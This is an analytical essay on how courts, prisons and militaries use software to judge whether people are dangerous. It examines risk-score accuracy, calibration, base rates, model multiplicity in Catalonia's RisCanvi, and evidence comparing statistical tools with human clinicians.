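# Automated judgements of who is a threat, and whether machines can be trusted with decisions over liberty and life

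## What it means to call someone a threat, and what machines are asked to decide

Courts, prisons and armed forces have to decide whether particular people are dangerous, and they now use software to help with some of those decisions. A judge setting bail may see a numerical estimate of how likely the defendant is to be arrested again. A prison may use a similar estimate to decide how closely to guard someone, and a parole board may use one to decide whether to release him. In war, software sorts through surveillance data and proposes people and places to attack. Criminologists, economists, computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists have written extensively about the court tools, while philosophers and military lawyers have debated the military systems in a largely separate literature.

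In one fictional but realistic case, a man who has served eleven years for armed robbery is due for release. The panel that must approve it has his file, an interview with him, and a score that puts his chance of committing a violent offence within three years at 30%. In another, a drone's camera picks up a man at dusk, crossing a field near a front line with something long on his shoulder. The operator has the picture and software that labels the object a weapon with 85% confidence.

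In both cases, someone has to decide what to do to a man because of harm he may cause, without knowing whether he would cause it. If they overestimate the danger, he loses years, or his life, for nothing, and if they underestimate it, someone else may get hurt. Both cases raise the question of how far, if at all, a machine's estimate can justify the decision. But the panel can question the prisoner and see him again next year, whereas the operator may have less than a minute, does not know the man's name, and cannot reverse the decision.

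### Forecast, conduct and status

To call someone a threat is to claim that they will, or probably will, cause serious harm unless stopped. People make that claim on three different grounds, and they easily shift from one to another.

The panel relies on a forecast. The prisoner is doing nothing dangerous now, but the panel worries that he might in the next few years. A prison officer who sees one man running at another with a knife relies on conduct, because the attack is already under way. She is also predicting that the knife will land, but only seconds ahead and from the act itself. Armies can also rely on status. Under the law of armed conflict, a member of the enemy's armed forces is generally a lawful target because he belongs to them, even when he is asleep, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. A civilian loses his protection only while he takes a direct part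 in the fighting, so the judgement about him depends on his conduct.

Each ground needs its own evidence. A forecast rests on how other people with similar records later behaved. A judgement about conduct rests on what the person can be seen doing, and one about status needs proof of membership, such as a uniform or a place in a chain of command. The prisoner's 30% forecast does not show that he is attacking anybody, and an officer who struck him because of it could not plead self-defence. A uniform proves that a conscript cook is a combatant, but not that he would ever hurt anyone. The man in the field may well have a rifle on his shoulder, but in many farming districts that would show neither that he is attacking nor that he belongs to an army.

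These grounds overlap somewhat. Past assaults raise the forecast of future ones, and soldiers are more likely than civilians to shoot. The trouble starts when someone gives a forecast the authority of one of the other grounds. Suppose an analyst notes that the man in the field often visits a house where fighters meet, and that most of the other visitors are fighters. The analyst is drawing an inference from what other people turned out to be, the same kind of reasoning that produced the prisoner's score, but may enter it in the file as proof that this man is a fighter.

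A milder version occurs in prisons. Heidi Washington, director of the Michigan Department of Corrections, justified a new way of assigning security levels by saying that prisoners' placement should fit "their current behaviors and needs", as Mathews (2026) reported in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. But her department's main claim for the system is that it will better predict future violence. Its output is therefore a forecast, although current behaviour may well be one of the inputs.

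The grounds for treating someone as a threat also end differently. An attacker can drop the knife and a soldier can surrender, but no single act by a prisoner cancels a forecast about him. A year of perfect behaviour can at most lower his score, and only if the formula uses facts he can change.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the research on court tools in *Man and Machine*, list the predicted outcomes as rearrest, failure to appear in court, and new conviction. A defendant who misses a hearing because he could not get off work counts as a failure to appear but has harmed nobody, so even a perfect forecast of these outcomes would not be enough to identify threats.

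### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates how likely a stated outcome is. Typical inputs are age, current charges and earlier convictions. A judge can see these too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the judge may also notice things the data do not capture, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, and may be swayed by things that should not count, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue.

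The calculation yields a probability, and somebody has to turn it into a decision. The authorities set a threshold and treat anyone whose estimated probability is above it as a threat. Wherever they set it, some people will be misjudged. A false positive is a harmless person judged to be a threat, and a false negative is a dangerous person judged to be harmless. The number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of the group that goes on to do the predicted thing.

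Imagine 1,000 prisoners, of whom 100 would commit a violent offence if released. The base rate is 10%. A made-up but not unrealistic tool might sort them like this:

| | Would commit a violent offence | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Judged a threat | 60 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) |
| Judged harmless | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) |

The tool correctly flags 60 of the 100 dangerous prisoners and clears 720 of the 900 harmless ones. But 180 of the 240 people it flags, or three in four, are harmless, mostly because there are nine times as many harmless prisoners as dangerous ones.

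Lowering the threshold might catch 80 of the dangerous prisoners but would also flag 360 harmless ones. Raising it would spare more of the harmless and miss more of the dangerous. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a prediction should count as positive at a 20% risk of reoffending or at 45%, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crimes. They treat the choice as normative, and it seems unavoidably so. We can use data to work out how many errors of each kind a threshold produces, but not to decide how many harmless people it is acceptable to lock up to prevent one assault. The operator watching the field faces the same choice over his 85%, although that figure concerns a present fact, which a second look from a better angle might settle.

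In real cases, nobody sees the whole table. If the authorities keep all 240 flagged prisoners in custody, the 180 flagged in error have no chance to prove it. Researchers call this gap in the evidence selective labels. The gap is even wider in war, because a man killed on suspicion can never show what he would have done.

### Advising, closing off an option, and acting alone

The harm a false positive does depends on how an institution uses the score. In most courts and prisons, a person makes the decision and treats the score as advice. Testimony to Canada's Parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca, illustrates how this works in prisons. Two rating scales produce a score, and a parole officer with specialised training then assesses the prisoner's adjustment to the institution, the risk of escape and public safety. The final security level sometimes differs from the one the score indicated.

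American guidance treats some of this disagreement as healthy. *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment* recommends that staff use their professional judgement to override the scored level for 5 to 15% of prisoners. Their reasons may have nothing to do with danger. Hamilton and Kigerl (2016), who worked on a new classification tool for Nebraska's prisons, found that staff there often overrode the existing one because of bed space or the availability of programmes. A prisoner's security level in such a system is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous anyone thinks he is.

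A score can also close off an option without anyone deciding the particular case, if a law or policy attaches a fixed consequence to a category. Louisiana's parole score automatically barred one prisoner from applying for early release, according to Dir.bg's *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI*, a Bulgarian news report that draws on an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica. A legislature can give advisory software this power by changing a sentence in a statute, without changing the software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that in practice a human adjudicator makes the final decision, with or without algorithmic help. That fairly describes bail and sentencing hearings, but not a case in which the score prevents the hearing.

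An autonomous weapon goes further, because once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Military systems that recommend targets for an officer to approve still count as advisory under this classification, however quickly the officer approves them. None of the court and prison tools described below acts alone as an autonomous weapon does.

### What is in use

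Most of the instruments that courts and prisons use are point scales, which are much simpler than a chatbot, although public debate tends to call all these tools AI. In a point scale, facts about a person earn set numbers of points, staff or a computer add the points up, and the total places the person in a category. The Nebraska tool, for example, uses the total score to sort prisoners into four groups, labelled high violent, high serious, moderate and low.

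The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use when deciding on release before trial, has nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that its designers appear to have set the points by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating how much each fact raises or lowers the odds of an outcome, and then rounded the results to whole numbers to make scoring easier. They report that most instruments in use around the world seem to rest on such classical statistics. The only working example of advanced machine learning they could identify belongs to the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. It uses a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees fitted to past cases.

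Institutional inertia is only part of the reason for this. Machine learning gains most when the data are rich, as with images, sound or text, and a criminal record contains only a few items, such as age, past offences and employment. In simulations, machine learning has beaten the older methods only some of the time. It is also harder to explain to the person whose liberty is at stake.

Even a simple formula can be kept secret. COMPAS, the best-known American tool, is sold by Equivant, which publishes little about how it works, although researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. It estimates how likely a person is to be violent, to reoffend or to cause trouble before trial. SADO's *How Personal Data and Algorithms Send People to Prison*, from Michigan's public defender office for appeals, describes a Wisconsin case in which the court upheld a man's six-year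 sentence even though he could not examine the formula behind his score, because it was a trade secret. In Europe, Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to commit further violence.

Michigan is about to add another such system. In late October 2026 its Department of Corrections announced that it would pilot a classification system at selected men's prisons. It developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. The pilot was set to start on December 1, and coverage from early November still described it as upcoming. The state holds about 32,000 prisoners at four general security levels. How freely prisoners move, how closely staff watch them, and whether they can take some kinds of vocational training or higher education depends on their level.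 The new system will draw on data continuously instead of collecting it on a schedule, as the present one does.

The department expects the change to improve its prediction of future violence by about 30%. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, noted that the department did not explain how it arrived at this figure. The figure means little without that explanation. It cannot always mean 30% more correct judgements, because the invented tool in the table above is already right about 780 prisoners in 1,000, and 30% more would be 1,014. It might mean that the system misses fewer violent prisoners, raises fewer false alarms, or does better on one of the statistical measures of accuracy that researchers use. These improvements would have very different consequences for prisoners.

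It is also unclear which role the software will play. Cartwright lists several questions the state has yet to answer, including whether staff can override the software's classifications. Recidiviz's general product page, *Dynamic Classification*, describes a scoring model whose results staff can override, with their reasons recorded. The model can also trigger a new classification between annual reviews if state policy allows. This suggests that the software would advise staff, but the page describes what the product can do, and Michigan may set it up differently. It is also doubtful whether the software should be called AI. The department mentions only "evidence-based and historical data", and Recidiviz's list of its own uses of AI includes tasks such as summarising case notes, drafting reports and matching people with jobs, but not risk scoring.

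The same label has caused confusion in Britain, where The National ran the headline *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* in October 2026. Justice Transcribe, the tool that the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, wrote about on the same day, records and summarises meetings between probation officers and the people they supervise, but does not assess anybody. The government estimates that it will save officers around 450,000 hours a year, according to the auditor's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*. Over 12,000 officers have access to it, and the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* counts more than 1.5 million summarised meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026.

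In November 2025, after prisons had released 91 people by mistake since April, the British government also promised up to £10 million for technology, including AI tools to help staff calculate sentences correctly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Deputy Prime Minister announces new measures*. A wrong release date can free a dangerous person or hold a harmless one too long, but the software that calculates the date doesn't estimate whether the prisoner is dangerous.

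According to these official descriptions, the British software handles paperwork. Transcription is the riskier of its two uses. If a summary omits or misstates what a man said about his drinking and the officer does not notice, the mistake stays in the file that somebody may later use to judge whether he is dangerous.

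## How accurately future violence and crime can be predicted

Calling a risk tool reliable can mean that it ranks people correctly, so that those who go on to offend tend to have higher scores than those who don't. It can also mean that its probabilities are accurate, so that about 30% of the people it scores at 30% offend, or that it is consistent, so that a prisoner would get the same result from any other formula that works equally well. A tool can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Most of the published evidence concerns ranking, which is of limited help to a parole panel considering one prisoner's percentage.

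### How well the tools rank people

The usual measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later offended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.70, the tool ranks the wrong person higher in about three pairs out of ten. Researchers like the AUC because it does not depend on the threshold above which an agency treats someone as high risk, so they can compare tools that agencies use differently. For the same reason, it does not measure the errors in any actual set of decisions.

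*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six instruments that courts use before trial. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. An older meta-analysis, *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012), pooled results from 73 samples and 24,827 people. Its average AUC was 0.72 for violent offending, 0.74 for sexual offending and 0.66 for crime in general.

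In the most careful of these reviews, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) looked for studies that had tested 11 common tools on new groups of people. They found 36, covering 597,665 people. For two of the tools they found no eligible study, and for another two, including the British tool OASys, they found only studies by the tools' own developers. Their main analysis kept the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no developer among the authors. The AUCs in those studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R, one of the most widely used tools in the world, scored between 0.58 and 0.69.

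People describe these figures very differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results "good to excellent", and *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, a defence of the tools, also finds good accuracy, including for violent crime. Fazel and colleagues call the sentencing results "poor to moderate", although the two ranges largely overlap. Much of this disagreement is about wording. A common grading scheme, used in the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, counts 0.64 to 0.70 as good and 0.71 or above as excellent. A tool can therefore be rated excellent even if it puts nearly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Fazel and colleagues declined to use any such scheme because the published ones are inconsistent with each other.

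The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. Fazel and colleagues judged that 14 of the 16 studies in their main analysis had a high risk of bias, because of problems such as incomplete outcome records or poor handling of differences in follow-up time. Small studies and studies by developers tended to report higher AUCs. The review mentions OxRec, a newer tool for people leaving prison, as a better one, with an AUC of 0.76 in its first external test. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71. Seena Fazel helped to develop OxRec and co-wrote the English study, so his review's caution about developers applies to that study too.

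### Whether the stated probabilities are true

The AUC depends only on how a tool ranks people, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. But a panel might well release a prisoner whose score was 15% instead of 30%. To judge which figure is right, the panel needs evidence of calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities match what happens. Calibration is not enough on its own, because a tool that gave every prisoner the base rate for prisoners in general would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell them apart.

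Only two of the 36 studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration. Both compared the number of sexual reoffenders predicted by a tool called Static-99 with the number observed. In one study, the tool predicted 1.30 times as many reoffenders as were observed, although the sample was small and the result could be consistent with no error. In the other, it predicted 1.90 times as many. If it exaggerated everyone's risk by that much, a man with a stated risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 10 or 11%.

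The same problem affects tools that produce only categories. Fazel and colleagues point out that the actual reoffending rate in a "high risk" group could be 30% or 70%, and that readers could not tell which from the AUC alone. In principle, a tool could have a perfect AUC of 1 and still assign the wrong probability to every group.

Calibration often fails when an agency takes a tool to a new place, because the base rate there is different. Beaudry and colleagues found that OxRec was well calibrated in England after they updated the model. Such a correction is usually much easier than improving the ranking, but the agency has to find out what happened to the people it released and then adjust the formula. That effort is small compared with years of needless imprisonment, so it is hard to see a good excuse for skipping it.

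### The same tool at two base rates

How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which was 10% in the earlier example of 1,000 prisoners. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 people (5%) will be violent, and that a tool flags 70% of them and clears 70% of the rest. If higher scores always go with higher risk, the tool's AUC is at least 0.70, towards the upper end of the published ranges. The table shows its results for this group and for another in which 30% will be violent.

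| | 5% will be violent | 30% will be violent |
|---|---|---|
| Violent people flagged | 35 of 50 | 210 of 300 |
| Harmless people flagged | 285 of 950 | 210 of 700 |
| Share of those flagged who are violent | 11% | 50% |
| Share of those cleared who are violent | 2% | 16% |

The tool distinguishes dangerous people from harmless ones equally well in both groups. But in the low-risk group, 285 of the 320 people it flags would have hurt nobody, compared with half of those it flags in the high-risk group.

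We can see why by working in odds. A violent person has a 70% chance of being flagged and a harmless person has a 30% chance, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is violent by 70/30, or about 2.3. In the first group the odds start at 1 to 19, and the flag raises them to about 1 to 8. In the second they start at 3 to 7, and the flag makes them even. The flag is equally strong evidence in both groups, but the results differ because the starting odds do. The same calculation applies to software that labels objects in a drone's video.

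A developer who reports a tool's performance without the base rate has therefore not told a court how often a flag is right. Rare outcomes are also hard to predict usefully. Serious violence is rarer than crime in general, so a tool with the same AUC for both will raise more false alarms per correct flag when it predicts serious violence.

Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can be even more misleading. The tool in the table is 70% accurate in both groups. In the first group, a rule that declared everybody harmless would be 95% accurate, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in a similar example, but would identify no violent people. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of offenders correctly flagged and the share of non-offenders correctly cleared. Declaring everybody harmless scores only 50% on that measure.

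An agency can get far fewer false alarms if it acts only on the highest scores. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model built for a programme that could contact 100 people a month. Of the 100 people with the highest scores in the final test year, 82 were booked into jail within the following year. The rate was 46% among the top-scoring 5% of people and 2% among the bottom 5%. This is much better than the table would lead one to expect, and it is evidence that software can sometimes pick out individuals with confidence. But a jail booking need not involve violence, and the programme was choosing people to help, so a mistaken selection would do little damage. The model also achieved this precision only by selecting very few people, which left out most of those who would later go to jail.

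### A tool in use, and 78 possible replacements

Catalonia's prisons have used the risk assessment tool RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo (2026) examined 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, one of the more informative tests of any tool in this field. They measured how well RisCanvi's formula predicted who would return to prison, built replacements, and checked whether equally good replacements agreed about the same person.

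The version studied uses 43 facts about each prisoner. Twenty are static, such as the age at which he first committed a crime, and 23 are dynamic, such as his level of education. A logistic regression uses them to estimate the risk that he will be back in prison for a new crime within five years, and thresholds on that estimate place him in a low, medium or high risk category. Staff consider the category when advising on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation.

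To test the tool, Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended. They could not simply count returns to prison, because courts are slow and a person may go back to serve a sentence for a crime committed before their first term. They wrote the legal rules into a program and gave its results to researchers at the Catalan justice department, who checked random samples and explained the mistakes. After several rounds, the program matched the department's answers for all releases from 2010 to 2015. The dataset was 17 times larger than the one used for the existing formula.

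RisCanvi was tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024. It was right about 71.5% of them, but 71% did not return to prison, so predicting that nobody would return would have been almost as accurate. The tool missed 84% of those who did return, or about 460 of 545 people. It wrongly flagged only about 5% of those who stayed out.

Each replacement was either a simple point scale with whole-number weights or a machine-learning model called CatBoost, which an outside audit had recommended. Singh and Castillo required that a worse answer on any factor could never lower a person's score, so progress on a dynamic factor could not count against that person. The table gives the results for the 2019 releases.

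| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly flagged, of those who stayed out | Missed, of those who returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as deployed | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| New point scale | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Lowest of 78 point-scale scores | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The new models catch most of the people RisCanvi missed, but they wrongly flag more than 40% of those who stayed out of prison, and their plain accuracy is lower than the old tool's. Some of this change comes from using a cut-off that flags more people, which anyone could have done with the old formula. Every performance measure in the comparison depends on the cut-off, so they don't show how much better the new models rank people. The better data probably improved the ranking too, but the rise in balanced accuracy from 55% to about 70% overstates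 what retraining alone achieved.

The point scale, which a prison officer could work out by hand, predicted about as well as the machine-learning model CatBoost. This suggests that Catalonia would gain more from up-to-date records than from a more complicated method.

Singh and Castillo next examined whether equally accurate formulas put the same person in the same category. If they don't, that person's result depends on an arbitrary choice somebody made when buying or building the software. They assembled 78 point scales that kept error rates similar between groups and whose error on the training data was at most one percentage point worse than the best they had found. Two of the 78, drawn at random, gave the same answer for a random person in the test group 91% of the time. All 78 agreed for nearly 70% of the people.

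The models could have agreed with each other less often. Suppose each of many models misjudges 35% of people. Because there are only two possible answers, two models disagree about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong. Disagreement is therefore greatest when the errors are spread evenly, with 35% of the models wrong about each person. Two randomly chosen models would then disagree about roughly 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 of the people, or 45%. Singh and Castillo proved an exact version of this limit for any number of models. With 78 models, agreement could have fallen to about 54%.

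It stayed so high because the scales largely made the same mistakes about the same people, even though they gave quite different weights to the same facts. So if a prisoner's lawyer finds that 78 formulas give the same result for him, the choice of formula did not matter in his case, but the agreement is little evidence that the result is right.

For the other 30% or so of people, mostly those close to the cut-off, at least one of the 78 formulas gives a different result. Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score in these cases, so that a person counts as a risk only if every formula classifies him as one. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, and note that he seldom has the information to discover that another valid formula would have given him a lower score.

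Compared with the average single point scale, the policy would have flagged about 200 fewer people who stayed out, but missed about 75 more who returned. It also had a higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models, picking one at random or taking the highest score.

The way the training data was assembled may explain part of the policy's success. For releases between 2015 and 2018, the data included people who had already reoffended but not those who had stayed out, because their five years were not yet over when the model was supposed to be built. As a result, about 55% of people in the training data were reoffenders, against 29% in the test group. Models trained this way may well overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score would partly correct for that. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this and reply that any agency building a model would face the same gap in its recent records. That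 seems right, but a single model with a higher cut-off might have produced similar results, and they do not compare the policy with one.

They also say that their 91% describes only the models their procedure happened to produce, so another acceptable formula might still reverse a particular man's result. Earlier researchers often found much more disagreement on other data, including COMPAS records, perhaps because they placed fewer requirements on the models they compared. A prisoner's score may also depend on who filled in the form. In the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed, agreement between two assessors scoring the same person was mostly between 0.70 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect.

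### What the records leave out

All these figures compare forecasts with recorded outcomes rather than with the crimes themselves. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools*, the outcomes include arrests for any offence, new charges, convictions and reimprisonment. One study also counted people whose supervision was revoked for breaking its rules. Follow-up lasted from six months to more than ten years. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from psychiatric care. Of these studies, 47 measured violence by new recorded offences and 28 by new convictions.

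Arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending because police may arrest an innocent person, and they never learn of many assaults. Convictions have been tested in court, but fewer offenders are convicted than arrested. RisCanvi's outcome is narrower still, because it counts only people who enter prison to serve a new sentence. A man who commits an assault and receives a community sentence is therefore counted as not having reoffended. The measure also treats a return to prison for burglary the same as a return for murder.

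Gaps in the records of offending distort calibration in particular. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 released prisoners commit a violent offence and the courts convict 40 of them. A tool that matched the conviction records perfectly would put the average risk at 4%, but the true figure would be 10%. A panel that took the 4% to be the chance of violence would be too lenient. If the tool predicted rearrest instead, its estimate could be too low or too high, since some of those arrested have done nothing.

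The records can also make a tool's ranking look more accurate than it is. If the police watch high-scoring people more closely, they will catch more of them. Singh and Castillo warn that a tool trained on rearrests may feed this pattern back into later predictions, especially where police arrest some groups more readily than others. Other gaps in the records probably make tools look less accurate than they are. In 10 of the 16 studies in the main sentencing analysis, researchers usually had access only to one American state's records, so someone who moved away and robbed a shop in another state would appear not to have reoffended. A high score for that person would then wrongly count as a false positive.

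Even a change in the recorded reoffending rate can be hard to interpret. Among people released from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2014, 44% returned within five years, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. The pandemic disrupted both crime and the courts during the later period, so the 2019 group may have committed fewer crimes, or fewer of their crimes may have led to prison. Prison admissions alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

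### Whether there is a ceiling

After decades of work, most tools still have AUCs of around 0.7 or below. Their errors may come from data that lack the facts that matter, from a formula that uses the data badly, or from chance. Only the errors due to chance would set a permanent limit, so these AUCs alone don't show that human behaviour can't be predicted much better. Researchers who study the prediction of ordinary lives have tried to separate these causes.

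Their best-known experiment is the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020. The organisers had detailed surveys of American children born in large cities around 2000. They gave 160 teams the data from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six withheld outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. The organisers scored the predictions by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best entry scored about 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades, and that no entry scored above 0.06 for the other four outcomes. The winning models were only slightly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

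Six outcomes in a few thousand families cannot show that lives are unpredictable in principle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this objection in detail, noting that "life outcomes" is a very mixed category and that larger samples or better questions might raise the scores. It accepts the weaker conclusion that predictions from the kind of data usually available are likely to be poor.

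Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) addressed part of the objection in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They returned to the same families and predicted 484 outcomes instead of six, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including the child's height and whether the parents were married to each other, with R² above 0.6. But the elaborate models rarely did much better than a regression with a single variable, and their median advantage in R² was 0.01.

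These results do not transfer directly to prisons. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, while many official tools look ahead by months. They knew far more about each family than a court knows about a defendant, but their analysis covered only 2,121 families, and government databases can be much larger. They also left out several newer methods, such as models trained in advance on many different tables of data, because these were not yet standard enough to run hundreds of times. Their test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models did not have to predict outcomes for a later generation, whose circumstances might have changed.

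Sample size now looks like a less promising explanation for poor predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used a survey of 1,382 people whose outcomes were known, and others used government records on about six million people. Models were scored by F1, which combines the share of actual births a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen, and has a maximum of 1. The top survey model scored 0.76 and the top model using government records scored 0.59. Different base rates in the two groups account for part of the gap, but the models using government records still did no better after adjustments for this. Adding data on more than about 100,000 people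 hardly improved the predictions.

More advanced methods did not help either. A language model adapted to people's life histories and another modern neural network both scored 0.57, slightly behind a conventional set of decision trees. The contest took place in 2024, so a newer model might do better. For crime, *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) similarly cites a study in which a random forest did not outperform logistic regression at predicting sexual reoffending. In the jail-booking study, however, random forests consistently came first.

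The survey was so useful because it asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model with that one variable scored 0.64, and two of the strongest models did substantially worse without it. Similarly, the facts in a prison file, such as age and past convictions, could be poor substitutes for knowing what a man plans to do and whom he plans to see. But prisoners' answers about their plans would probably be less reliable than the Dutch survey answers, because a prisoner who wants parole has a strong reason to say he will not reoffend, while the survey respondents had little reason to lie about wanting a baby.

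Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated a population in which people differed only in age, partnership and intentions, and the month of conception, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed were random. A model given all the information except these random outcomes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a population like the survey's. The real models scored well below that, so the difference must come from missing information, weak methods or kinds of chance the simulation left out, such as a couple separating.

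Violence probably depends more on chance events. Whether a man with a bad temper stabs someone this year may depend on who sits next to him in a bar. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 40 families from a long-running study, held to find out why predictions about them fail. Drawing on that work, Cantrell and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines over longer periods because small differences between people have time to grow and unforeseen events intervene. If so, any upper limit on accuracy is lower for a five-year forecast than for a five-week one, and it also depends on which outcome is being predicted.

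No one has measured the chance events behind violence as doctors have measured the monthly odds of conception, so a similar simulation of violence would rest mostly on guesses. The low AUCs of tools designed in the 1990s do not establish how predictable violence is either. RisCanvi missed 84% of the people who returned to prison, but that was not a fixed limit. Retrained models with a different cut-off missed fewer than 20%, though they raised many more false alarms.

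## Whether machines predict danger better than judges and clinicians

A tool that ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round may still be worth using, because the judge or psychiatrist who would otherwise decide makes mistakes too. Most defences of automated risk assessment rest on that comparison. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Someone has to decide whether to detain this person or let him go.
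2. The machine would make fewer or less harmful errors than the person it replaces.
3. Whoever would make fewer or less harmful errors should decide.
4. So the machine should decide.

The first premise is hard to dispute at a bail hearing, since a judge who declines to decide leaves the defendant in jail. The third is a moral claim, and many people who reject the conclusion do so because they deny this premise. Researchers can test only the second, which is about a particular machine, a particular kind of decision-maker and a particular decision. Evidence about one combination often does not apply to another.

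### Clinicians put to the test

In 1954, before courts used computers, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of using facts about a person to make a forecast. In the clinical method, someone reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a fixed formula combines the facts. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

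Later reviews supported his conclusion. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 41 studies that found statistical methods reliably better across a range of outcomes and "clearly superior" for violence and other crime. Consistency probably explains part of the advantage, because a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time.

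Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. The formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but the person knows that he has just broken his leg. A parole panel sometimes knows a similar fact, such as that a prisoner has had a severe stroke. Whether human judgement beats the formula overall depends on how often people spot such facts, and how often they overrule the formula because of facts that turn out not to matter.

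Studies of this kind seldom reveal how often clinicians are wrong about the people they keep locked up, but a 1966 US Supreme Court ruling produced some evidence. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital for mentally ill offenders after his prison sentence ended, without the safeguards it gave other patients. The court held this unconstitutional, and the state moved more than 960 patients in a similar position to ordinary mental hospitals, although professionals had judged them too dangerous for such places. Some later went home. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed the patients and found that only about one in five assaulted anyone over the next four years.

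If we read the original judgements as forecasts of an assault, roughly four in five were false positives. That is damaging evidence against the clinicians, though some patients had grown old in custody, and hospital care may have prevented some violence. A psychiatrist who thought a one-in-five chance of assault justified detention might also say that the forecasts had been about right.

The Baxstrom studies did not compare the clinicians with a machine. The closest to a comparison was *Some Refinements in the Measurement and Prediction of Dangerous Behavior* (Cocozza and Steadman, 1974), which reanalysed the data and found that age and criminal record, particularly in combination, were highly related to later arrest and dangerous behaviour. But the outcomes were already known, and finding a pattern in known outcomes is much easier than forecasting them. The releases are good evidence that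 clinicians overestimated danger, but weak evidence that a formula would have done better.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

A study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) suggested that the machine's advantage was much smaller. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average, they were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

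COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) reports that Dressel and Farid also matched its accuracy with a logistic regression that had only two inputs, so most of the questions seem to have added little on these cases. No judges took part in the experiment, so it cannot establish that judges predict as well as COMPAS.

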